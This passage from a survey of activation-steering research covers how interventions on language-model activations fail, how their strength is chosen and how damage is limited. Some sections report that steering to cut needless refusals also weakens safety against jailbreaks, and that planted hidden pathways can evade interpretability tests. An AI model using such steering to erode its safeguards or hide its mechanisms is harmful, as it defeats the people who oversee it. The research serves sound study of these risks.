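A test further downstream did better. Liu and Chen clamped every later neuron to the range it takes on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove neurons outside their normal ranges, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural. More elaborate versions helped in some of these cases, but none was reliable.

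Methods that search for an effective direction were the most likely to find a hidden pathway. When distributed alignment search ran on a model with planted pathways of the detectable kind, those pathways supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. The share reached about 30% in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B on the "is" or "are" task, when the researchers barred the search from the directions that normally carry the answer.

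The illusion therefore seems rare in ordinary use, as far as this test can detect, and more common when an algorithm optimises for effect. There is the same reason to be suspicious of a single neuron picked from a sweep of the whole model.

### Training an intervention to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues' remedy applies to methods that learn their intervention, such as distributed alignment search. For each altered state ĥ, they average the natural states that already have the intended combination of values. They then add a penalty for differing from this average t in position or direction:

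penalty = ½ · ‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ · cos(ĥ, t)

In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without changing the intervention's accuracy.

They tested a version of the penalty that applies only to the meaningful directions. In an invented task, a small network sorted states of 18 numbers into ten classes, where two of the numbers mattered and 16 were noise. Training with the penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the usual objective, and both reached over 99% accuracy. The penalty also gave better results when they transferred the learned directions to classes with a different spacing. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on held-out classes.

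The evidence for better transfer comes only from this toy task. The penalty also reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. It can't be used when a neuron is scaled by a fixed factor, because that intervention has no parameters to train. Liu and Chen tried a related penalty on unnatural activity in the later layers of GPT-2. It cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, but it did not help when they excluded the normal directions from the search.

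### Is leaving the natural range what ruins text?

A steered model can give the right answer through the wrong pathway in fluent text. Xu and colleagues argued in February 2026 that unnatural states are also what makes text incoherent. In their view, natural states lie on or near a manifold, a thin, possibly curved region inside the much larger space of possible states. They assume that a state's validity, a number between 0 and 1 for how well the later layers can handle it, never rises as the state moves away from this region.

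Their validity-decay factor D is the average validity at a steering coefficient α:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the coefficient at which the steered state comes closest to the manifold, L sets how far the state can move before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Each of the three has one value for positive coefficients and another for negative ones. Xu and colleagues then model the two quantities they had measured, the preference for a concept and the model's ability to give a valid answer at all (its utility), both as log-odds:

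preference = (k·α + c) · D(α) + b  
utility = u · D(α) + b′

The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. Steering raises preference at rate k, while utility only decays. The following invented example uses α₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, k = 1 and u = 5, with the other constants at zero.

| Coefficient α | Validity D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
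| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.3 |

Preference rises almost in a straight line, peaks, and then falls as the loss of validity outweighs the push. The formulas explained more than 95% of the variation in the measured curves in most cases, and 83% in the worst, across two models, three sets of test questions, and both steering vectors and trained weight changes.

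However, a close fit is weak evidence for the explanation, because the curves have simple shapes and the formulas have many adjustable constants, nine for preference and eight for utility. The researchers also inferred validity from the outputs and did not measure how far the steered states were from natural ones. The results show that a decaying factor describes the curves, but not that distance from the manifold causes the decay.

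*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026) gives more direct support. It compares steering along the curved path that natural states follow between neighbouring concepts with steering in a straight line. It reports that in four settings, the curved path gave output probabilities close to those of the unmodified model, while the straight line gave probabilities far from them. This links unnatural states to unnatural predictions, but it does not show at what point such predictions turn into unreadable text.

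### The same size of change, different damage

If unnatural states ruin text just by being far from normal, pushes of the same size should do similar damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested a version of this prediction in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (May 2026), using Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model. They picked three sparse-autoencoder features, linked to philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. In one condition they subtracted 1,000 units of the philosophy direction, and in another they subtracted 500 units of all three directions together. As a control, they subtracted 1,000 units of each of 50 random directions.

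They described each push by the ratio of the steered residual stream's length to its original length, and by the cosine between the steered and original streams. Both numbers were nearly identical across the three conditions. Together they imply an added vector roughly 1.2 times as long as the original stream, a relative dose of 1.2 in Liu's terms.

| Intervention | Length ratio | Cosine | Variety of words (unsteered = 1) | Replies with placeholder codes |
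|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1.57 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1 of 90 |
| Three features | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 7 of 72 |
| 50 random directions | 1.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 6 of 2,400 |

Suppressing the single feature replaced the model's usual topics with vague talk about strategy. Suppressing all three left the outline of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+". Under random directions, the model usually changed the subject but still did the task. In a pilot with five random directions, 31 of 40 recipes kept their structure and mentioned olive oil or tomato.

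The random control shows that not every push of this size produces placeholder codes. The contrast was clearest in prompts with a rigid format, such as soup recipes, where the codes appeared in 4 of 12 replies with three features suppressed and in 2 of 400 with random directions. The counts with all three features suppressed are small, but the gap is too wide to be chance. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the push. None of the 360 replies contained the codes, but between 8% and 54% of them were degenerate, compared with 4% for the original three. The original set therefore caused a distinctive kind of damage, though not the most damage.

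Random pushes also did harm, reducing Qwen's variety of words by a third. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a model's assistant character, similarly found that between 20 and 36 of 50 random directions per layer visibly changed the output when given the strength of a typical feature. None of them reproduced the effects of the features that make the model act as an assistant.

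Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude from the Qwen results that all the conditions cause damage, but of different kinds. Their results for the other two models are stronger. In Gemma-2-2B, amplifying three features made 58.3% of replies to unrelated tasks degenerate, compared with 1.7% for random pushes of the same size. In Llama-3.1-8B, they again matched three conditions for size, with length ratios of 1.62 to 1.74.

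| Llama-3.1-8B, suppression | Degenerate replies | Variety of words (unsteered = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Three features | 20.8% | 0.30 |
| One feature, matched for size | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| Random directions, matched for size | 0% | 0.90 |

In these two models, the direction of the push decided whether the text broke. The difference between pushing one feature and pushing three held up less well. In Llama, suppressing a single feature more strongly did about as much damage as suppressing three, so the extra damage from suppressing them jointly came from the size of the push. Amplifying the features instead reduced variety to 0.42 for the joint push and 0.79 for the single one.

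These results show that the length ratio and the cosine alone do not determine the damage. They do not directly test the manifold account, because two states with the same length ratio and cosine can lie at different distances from natural states. They are still some evidence against it, because random pushes did less harm than pushes along feature directions. If natural states fill only a thin region, a random direction should point almost entirely out of it, so random pushes should do at least as much harm.

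One reason may be that the later layers respond weakly to most directions and strongly to a few. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that scrambling the direction of one large component of the residual stream was far more disruptive than shrinking its length, which is what one would expect given normalization.

### A few sharp directions inside the vector

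In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (October 2026) traced much of the trouble with steering to a small part of the steering vector. They measured how well steering works with the loss −ln p(target), where the target is a token that typically begins the desired reply, such as "I" for a refusal. They then examined how this loss curves when the steering vector changes slightly in each direction.

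The bend is the second derivative, or curvature. A step of size ε along a direction with curvature λ adds about ½·λ·ε² to the loss, apart from the effect of the slope. With a step of 0.1, a curvature of 1 adds 0.005 and a curvature of 100 adds 0.5. Azizi and colleagues call the directions with the largest curvature sharp. In their 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the sharpest direction they found had 50 to 3,727 times the curvature of the flattest. In their mathematical analysis, sharpness comes mainly from the later layers, which turn small changes along these directions into large changes in the logits.

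They then removed the vector's components along the 15 sharpest directions e₁ to e₁₅:

v_cleaned = v − (e₁·v)·e₁ − … − (e₁₅·v)·e₁₅

Removing those components barely alters the vector, because they account for only 1% to 5% of its squared length. Even at 5%, the cleaned vector keeps 97% of the original length and has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original. Finding the directions took 12 prompts and about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU.

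The cleaned vector scored better than the original in all 25 comparisons of generated text, which covered positive sentiment, honest disagreement and refusal in three models. The differences were largest for refusal of harmful requests. The original vector was supposed to strengthen refusal but weakened it in two of the models.

| Model | Refusals, unsteered | Original vector | Cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
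| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

In Mistral-7B, the keyword rule missed many refusals. With a language model as judge, the refusal rate at one layer was 52% without steering, 68% with the original vector and 88% with the cleaned one.

In the four refusal cases where the original vector worked backwards, removing its sharp directions beat reversing its sign by 23 to 38 percentage points. The sharp directions differed from those in which the model's states naturally vary most. On one sentiment task, removing the sharp directions preserved the effect on the target token, while removing the 15 most variable directions spoiled it. Removing too many directions can reduce the benefit. In a test of honest disagreement in Llama, the benefit was largest with 5 directions removed and smaller with 25.

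Azizi and colleagues also steered with the sharp part alone, and it pushed behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. This is weaker evidence than the removal experiments, because they first stretched the sharp part to the length of the whole vector. A part with 2.6% of the squared length, as in Llama, has to grow about sixfold, so the test uses these directions at a strength they never have inside the original vector. The removal experiments show their effect at the original strength. In Llama, removing the sharp part cut the KL divergence from the unsteered model's predictions to between a quarter and a third of its previous value.

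### Which claims conflict

The manifold account and the curvature study disagree if validity depends only on ordinary distance. Removing a part with 2.6% of the squared length moves the steered state by about 16% of the length of the added vector, which seems too little to explain a three- to fourfold fall in KL divergence. Distance alone also doesn't explain why random directions did less harm than feature directions at an equal push. Xu and colleagues allow for such differences by letting L vary with the steering direction. Their account then describes how each vector's effects decay after they are measured, but it does not predict which vectors will do the most harm.

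The steering-grid study and the curvature study are compatible. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared whole vectors that pushed equally hard, and found different kinds of damage in Qwen and different amounts in Gemma and Llama. Azizi and colleagues changed a small part of one vector and improved its effect. Feature directions may contain more of the sharp components than random directions do, which would explain both results, but neither study measured this.

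The curvature results also don't show how much further the cleaned vector could be pushed before the text collapsed, because the comparisons of generated text used a coefficient of 3 or 5. The relative length of the push is still a rough guide to when text collapses, but in the Gemma and Llama results the onset also varies with direction, and a limit measured with random directions can be far too high for a feature direction.

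## What goes wrong while the text still reads well?

An intervention too weak to make the text incoherent can still weaken a model's safeguards, change behaviours nobody meant to change, or have no useful effect on a new model or prompt.

### Three kinds of specificity

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) call an intervention specific if it changes only what it is meant to change. They divide specificity into three parts and test each on steering vectors meant to reduce needless refusals, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

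| Part | What should stay the same | Test for needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| General specificity | Fluency and unrelated skills | Perplexity, general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K) |
| Control specificity | Closely related behaviours | Safe replies to plainly harmful requests |
| Robust specificity | Those related behaviours when the input changes | Safe replies to the same requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards |

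The researchers steered four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using vectors built in five ways. Some methods take a difference between average activations, and others train the vector. One removes the vector's component along the direction for genuine refusals. For each of the 20 combinations of model and method, they chose the steering strength that best separated answering harmless requests from answering harmful ones. The table gives the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points, with the unsteered score in brackets.

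| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests inside jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4 to +10 (84) | −10 to +1 (97) | −30 to −19 (55) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4 to +10 (84) | −3 to +5 (88) | −18 to −5 (60) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +16 to +32 (68) | −8 to +1 (95) | −15 to −8 (92) |
| Gemma-2-2B | +9 to +18 (63) | +4 (92) | −16 to −10 (60) |

Nineteen of the 20 combinations showed no statistically significant loss of general ability. The exception was a trained vector in Qwen, which cut MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. The other 19 may still have lost some ability. Each test used 500 questions, and MMLU losses of 7 or 8 points in the Llama models did not count as significant. Gemma scored zero on GSM8K before any steering because it ignored the required answer format, so its score could not fall. When the researchers graded the format leniently,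 the steered and unsteered models scored about the same.

In 16 of the 20 combinations, the models were also about as safe as before on plainly harmful requests. In the other four, safety fell by 7 to 10 points. This control check was easier to pass than the robustness check because the researchers had chosen both the training examples and the strength to preserve refusals of such requests.

Safety inside jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations. Goyal and Daumé report the drops relative to the starting level, so they describe a drop from 55% to 25% in Llama-3.1-8B as a 55% loss. Larger gains in helpfulness often came with larger losses of safety, but a method could also reduce safety without adding much helpfulness. One trained vector lowered the share of harmless requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered by 21 points on a second, harder set, and safety inside jailbreaks still fell by 19 points.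 A method that removed the component for genuine refusals also lowered safety inside jailbreaks, by 25 points in the same model.

To look for a cause, the researchers plotted Qwen's layer 20 activations at the last token of each prompt. The activations for harmful requests inside jailbreaks lay close to those for harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests probably also makes it more willing to answer these jailbreaks. The plot shows only the two directions in which the activations vary most, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

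The same pattern appeared when Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied text that contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models became more faithful to the text and answered questions about as accurately as before when given no text. But irrelevant or misleading text also influenced them more.

### Coherence can fall while benchmark scores hold

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found that standard benchmarks can also miss damage to the text itself. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and defeatism. Each steering vector was the difference between the model's average states when the system prompt told it to show the trait and when it was told to show the opposite. They added the vector to the residual stream at every token of the reply, after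 layer 16 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen (layer 16 for hallucination).

Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. A coherence score of 50 meant that the reply rambled but more or less made sense. For all six traits in both models, coherence fell at smaller coefficients and more steeply when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Suppression damaged the text only when the researchers pushed it too far.

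The scores below are for single replies from Qwen, not averages, so they only illustrate the fall. In both cases the system prompt already asked for the trait.

| Coefficient α | Humour: trait score | Humour: coherence | Defeatism: trait score | Defeatism: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
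| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

At α = 1, the humorous reply was a list of recycling tips in whole sentences, but its jokes and film references no longer made sense. Its trait score had risen by only 3 points, while its coherence had fallen by 33. At α = 2, most of the reply was the word "like". Under the same intervention, the defeatist reply's trait score rose much more and its coherence fell more slowly.

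Izawa and colleagues' explanation for the asymmetry is that suppressing a trait such as evil moves the model towards its ordinary replies, while amplifying it moves the model towards text that it rarely writes. If so, whether an intervention moves the model towards or away from its normal behaviour matters more than the sign of the coefficient. This would fit Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's Llama results, in which suppressing features did more damage than amplifying them, perhaps because ordinary replies depend on those features.

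The usual benchmarks did not predict the fall in coherence. MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.5% of its original level for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Perplexity, measured by giving the steered text to the unsteered model, rose in Qwen by a similar amount whether a trait was amplified or suppressed, although coherence fell unequally. In Llama it rose more when a trait was amplified, which roughly matched the fall in coherence. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, declined modestly, but only after coherence had fallen.

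A developer who raises the coefficient until MMLU accuracy drops could set it far too high, because multiple-choice questions need only short answers, which leave little room for the errors that build up over a long reply. Perplexity can also mislead, since a repetitive reply is easy to predict and can get a good score even when it is bad.

The coherence scores also have limits. Three people compared pairs of replies and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on which was more coherent 91.7% of the time. But each pair combined a reply scoring above 80 with one scoring between 10 and 30, so the agreement is little evidence that the scores can capture finer differences. The three people also noticed that incoherent replies often had words in capitals and no line breaks, so the scores may partly reflect style.

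Izawa and colleagues attribute the damage to steering the residual stream, which carries much information unrelated to the trait, and they reduced it by steering a few attention heads instead. In a larger model, Gemma-3-12B, coherence did not drop even when the trait was at its strongest. But they steered the attention output in that test, so it doesn't show that coherence would hold if they steered this model's residual stream equally strongly.

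### Behaviours that move together

Goyal and Daumé checked one or two related behaviours for each target, but steering can also affect behaviours with no obvious link to the target. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, call this entanglement. Their benchmark, formerly named SteeringControl, covers 18 datasets that measure refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral or political judgement. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five methods and measured two quantities:

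effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

The first average covers the datasets for the target behaviour, and the second covers all the others. Raising the target score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so the effectiveness is 0.5. If three other scores change by +0.1, −0.1 and 0, the entanglement is about 0.08. Squaring the changes prevents gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also counts useful improvements as entanglement.

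| Steering target | Other changes |
|---|---|
| Fewer refusals | More sycophancy and more attempts to prolong conversations. Judgement of simple moral questions worsened by up to 26% |
| Less hallucination | Political opinions shifted by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model |
| Less bias | Hallucination rates changed in Gemma and Qwen. Reducing one kind of bias could increase another |

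Scores for social behaviour fell the most, by up to 76%. Average entanglement with social behaviour and with moral or political judgement exceeded 10% in Llama and was about 5% in the other two models. For reasoning it was below 2% in every case, and a separate test on long documents also found little change.

The same intervention can have different side effects in different models. Making Llama refuse less also made it much more biased and worse at moral judgement, while Qwen hardly changed on these measures. Steering Llama to contradict a supplied text less often also weakened its refusals. When two methods targeted Llama's false claims about general facts, one also made it less likely to contradict a supplied text and the other made it more likely.

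Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a cause of the side effects, since a push along one direction would also affect any concepts that overlap with it. They call this a hypothesis because they measured scores and did not trace the changes inside the models. It would explain why side effects vary between models, since each model could arrange its concepts differently.

### Whether steering works on another model or prompt

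A method that works well in one model may do nothing in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on many more models than the original studies had used. Two of the methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples of a task, such as naming the capitals of countries. Adding it to the residual stream should make the model perform the task without examples. A task vector is the value of the residual stream at one layer on a prompt with five examples. It replaces the residual stream at that layer when the model runs on a prompt without examples.

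The researchers tried these methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation. They compared each steered model's accuracy with the same model's accuracy when its prompt contained five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached at least a given share of the five-example accuracy.

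| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures favor the methods, because they use the best layer for each combination. Even after a search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads, function vectors failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy in 24% of combinations.

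The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It changes the output scores without changing the residual stream. It compares the probabilities after the last layer with those computed from an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has grown most. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. At the best settings, accuracy in choosing the one true answer rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. The largest fall was from 44% to 39%, in Qwen2-72B.

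The original DoLa study used only the first Llama family and treated raw scores as if they were log probabilities. Correcting the scoring error reduced the gain on one measure from 23 points to 11 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama.

Da Silva and colleagues traced some of the failures to the assumptions behind the methods. DoLa relies on factual knowledge building up gradually from layer to layer, but in many models the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose sharply at the same layer. Function vectors rely on a few attention heads carrying the task. In one Mistral model, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving until it included half of all heads. The researchers found no difference in architecture that explained which models could be steered.

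Whether a vector appears to work can depend on the test questions. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, built vectors for traits such as openness and power-seeking from multiple-choice questions, and added them to Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On other questions from the same collection, the vectors worked at coefficients between 0 and 2 in the smaller model and between 0 and 6 in the larger one. On 540 new questions that resembled ordinary requests, the vectors had no obvious effect.

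The question format may explain part of this. The researchers took the activations for their vectors at the answer letter, "(A)" or "(B)", so the vectors may partly encode the choice of a letter, which open questions don't require. Goyal and Daumé's vectors mostly worked on a second set of needlessly refused requests, but these were the same kind of requests used to build the vectors, so the change from building to testing was smaller.

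Changing the language of the prompt leaves the intended effect largely intact but often makes the side effects worse. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for making Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters express 500 concepts. They chose one strength for each method using English prompts, then tested it on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 0 to 2 on each of three measures: expression of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The table gives results for the smaller model, relative to the unsteered model in the same language.

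| Method | Concept gained, English / other | Relevance lost, English / other | Fluency lost, English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt written for the concept | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR, trained to vary its strength by token | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained direction | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.40 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

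The difference-of-averages method expressed the concept as much in the other languages as in English, but it reduced relevance and fluency more than twice as much. Of 13 methods with a clear effect in English, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and 9 lost more fluency. A test that checks only whether the concept appears would not detect these losses.

Choosing a new strength for each test can also hide such failures. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) avoids this by using a separate set of questions to choose one strength, then keeping it for all later tests, including those with changed inputs.

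### Why some studies find little loss

Several studies report that steering does little or no harm to general ability. Park and colleagues, for example, saw no systematic loss on seven benchmarks when they shifted their investment neuron. These findings are compatible with the damage described above, because researchers chose the steering strength differently and measured different things.

| Study | How the researchers set the strength | Change on knowledge or reasoning tests |
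|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Daumé | Best trade-off on validation questions | No significant loss in 19 of 20 combinations |
| Siu and colleagues | Best result among settings that barely changed predictions on ordinary requests | Below 2% |
| Izawa and colleagues | A range of coefficients | MMLU within 0.5%, except for hallucination |
| Hao and colleagues | Fixed at 2 | MMLU up 3.7% in the 8B model and down 8.4% in the 70B model |

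Siu and colleagues rejected any setting whose average KL divergence from the unsteered model exceeded 0.1 on ordinary requests. Without this filter, steering for fewer refusals or less hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Their low figures for reasoning therefore apply to mild interventions. Goyal and Daumé likewise tuned the strength to avoid one kind of harm, but a kind they had not tuned for appeared.

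In the results of Hao and colleagues, whether the larger model seems sturdier depends on the measure. The 70B model kept its text coherent at higher coefficients than the 8B model, but it lost more on MMLU at a coefficient of 2. Both figures in the table are for vectors built from 89 examples. With a single example, MMLU accuracy fell by 31% in the 8B model and by 60% in the 70B model, so a fair comparison also has to use vectors built from the same number of examples.

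The choice of text affects perplexity in a similar way. Hao and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with a feature for French. In a random sample of texts, its predictions improved most on a French text and worsened most on a Dutch one. Averaged over many texts, the two effects might nearly cancel out. When they steered the 8B Llama model towards various traits, even a coefficient of 1 made its normal answers less likely on almost every topic.

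Most studies compare the steered model with an unsteered one, which counts any harm from the request itself as damage from steering. In the test by Yang and colleagues, even a prompt that asked for the concept made replies less relevant, because the concept often had nothing to do with the question. They therefore also compared steering with prompting, using the average of 11 measures of side effects. In both models, any activation steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also had greater side effects. A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but its average loss was about 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.12 in the larger one, after each measure was rescaled by its range.

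An average of this kind weights every measure equally, so small changes on the others can hide a serious loss on one. The methods also ranked differently from one measure to another. At low strengths, some interventions improved scores unrelated to the target. These gains vanished or became losses when the researchers reversed the direction of the push, so they came from the particular direction and not from a general benefit of small disturbances.

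## How can the strength be chosen and the damage limited?

No formula yet gives the right strength for a new model and behaviour, so researchers have to search for it. The damage also depends on which neurons, directions, tokens and parts of the model the intervention changes. Several methods published in 2026 limit the damage by choosing one of these more carefully.

### Searching within a quality limit

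Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest coefficient at which the model still works, then searching below it for the coefficient that has the strongest effect while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

Their theory predicts that when the coefficient is too large, probability concentrates on a few words and the output stops depending on the prompt. To check for both, a researcher can keep doubling the coefficient and measure, on a few dozen unrelated prompts, the total probability of the five most likely next words and how much the predictions differ between prompts. If the model fails somewhere between 8 and 16, the rest of the search can stay below 8. Expressing the coefficient as a multiple of the residual stream's length gives a better starting range, especially for a new layer.

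Cross-entropy on ordinary text is the simplest measure of quality, and limiting its increase to 0.05 nats lets perplexity rise by about 5%. But steered replies can ramble even when benchmark scores hold steady, so a judge should also score the replies. The researcher should then test the chosen coefficient on new prompts, because the best of 20 settings scores highest partly by luck.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, measured the trade-off on an easily scored task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to write one question about a debate topic. The prompt did not say what kind of question to ask, so the steering vector had to determine which of seven kinds the model wrote. Across 200 topics, another model judged the kind of each question and scored its fluency and form from 0 to 5.

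Larger coefficients produced more questions of the intended kind, but eventually lowered fluency. For questions about causes and evidence, fluency fell at smaller coefficients than for the other kinds. Morise suggests that the unsteered model rarely asks such questions and therefore needs stronger steering to produce them.

Steering looks much less effective when the output must also be fluent. With the best coefficient, about 70% of the questions meant to be about causes actually were, but this fell to 44% when the fluency score had to be at least 4.5.

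Morise repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B with a stricter limit of 4.9 and compared steering to putting an instruction in the prompt. The table shows the share of questions that were of the intended kind.

| Kind of question | Steering at layer 20 | Steering at layer 31 | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Causes | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Scope | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
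| Consequences | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Implementation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Evidence | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Alternatives | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Steering at layer 31 beat the instruction on five of the seven kinds. The comparison is biased towards steering, because Morise kept the best of 34 settings for each entry and tried only one instruction. The difference is small enough for this bias to matter on most kinds, but not on questions about scope, where the instruction mostly failed.

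### A separate factor for every neuron

Capability-Preserving Neuron Steering (CANS), introduced by Wu and colleagues in October 2026, chooses a scaling factor for every feed-forward neuron at once. It bases these factors on estimates of how much each neuron contributes to the target behaviour and how much changing that neuron disturbs the model's ordinary output.

To estimate the contribution, they collect replies that the unmodified model wrote and mark the words that express the behaviour, such as "not ethical" in a refusal. They take the average log probability of these words, with its sign reversed if the aim is to make them rarer. The gradient g is the rate at which this quantity changes with the neuron's scaling factor s, starting from s = 1:

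g = sum over token positions of (activation × gradient with respect to the activation), averaged over replies

If g is 2, raising the factor from 1 to 1.1 should raise the average log probability by about 0.2, which makes the marked words about 22% more likely. If g is negative, the factor should be below 1.

The cost F comes from ordinary text. The unmodified model continues passages from a Wikipedia collection by up to 64 tokens, four times each. For every continuation, the researchers compute how fast its log probability changes with the neuron's factor:

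F = average of (rate of change of ln p(continuation) with s)²

This is the neuron's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a probability distribution is to small changes in its parameters. It gives an estimate of the KL divergence between the original and the scaled model:

KL ≈ ½ · sum over neurons of F · (s − 1)²

The KL divergence is zero at s = 1 and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero and the estimate has no term proportional to s − 1. Wu and colleagues add the median F to every neuron's F, because a neuron with an F near zero would otherwise get a very large scaling factor.

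CANS then makes the sum of g · (s − 1) as large as possible while keeping the estimated cost within a budget ε. At the best solution, a little extra budget buys the same gain from every neuron, since otherwise moving budget between neurons would help. Each change is therefore proportional to g/F:

s − 1 = √(2ε / sum of g²/F) · g/F

Suppose a model has two neurons with g = (2, 2) and F = (1, 4), where F already includes the added median, and the budget is 0.5. The sum of g²/F is 4 + 1 = 5, and √(2 × 0.5 / 5) is about 0.447. The changes are 0.447 × 2 ≈ 0.89 and 0.447 × 0.5 ≈ 0.22, so the factors are 1.89 and 1.22. Both neurons contribute equally to the behaviour, but changing neuron 2 disturbs ordinary text more, so its factor rises less.

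| Method | Change to neuron 1 | Change to neuron 2 | Estimated cost | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANS | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 2.24 |
| Same change for both | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.79 |
| CANS with a cap of 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 1.95 |

For the same cost, the predicted gain from CANS is 25% larger than from uniform scaling. The cap in the last row is the clipping step. For safety and toxicity, Wu and colleagues keep every factor between 0.25 and 1.75 to prevent extreme amplification and sign reversal. Clipping never raises the estimated cost, but it leaves part of the budget unused because CANS does not reassign it to other neurons.

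One backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons, so the computation takes little compute, and the values of F can be reused for every target behaviour.

### What CANS achieved

Wu and colleagues tested CANS on harmful requests, toxic text and false answers. They used Qwen3-4B for all three targets, along with a different Llama model for each. General ability is the average score on three tests of instruction-following, reasoning and knowledge. The table shows the percentage of unwanted responses, with the point change in general ability in brackets.

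| Target and model | Unmodified | CANS | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, Llama-3-8B | 14.0 | 1.0 (−3.6) | 2.8 (−3.8) |
| Harmful requests, Qwen3-4B | 15.5 | 1.8 (−1.1) | 8.0 (−0.4) |
| Toxic text, Llama-2-7B | 37.3 | 16.5 (+1.4) | 17.8 (−1.8) |
| Toxic text, Qwen3-4B | 19.2 | 1.0 (+0.5) | 4.5 (−0.6) |
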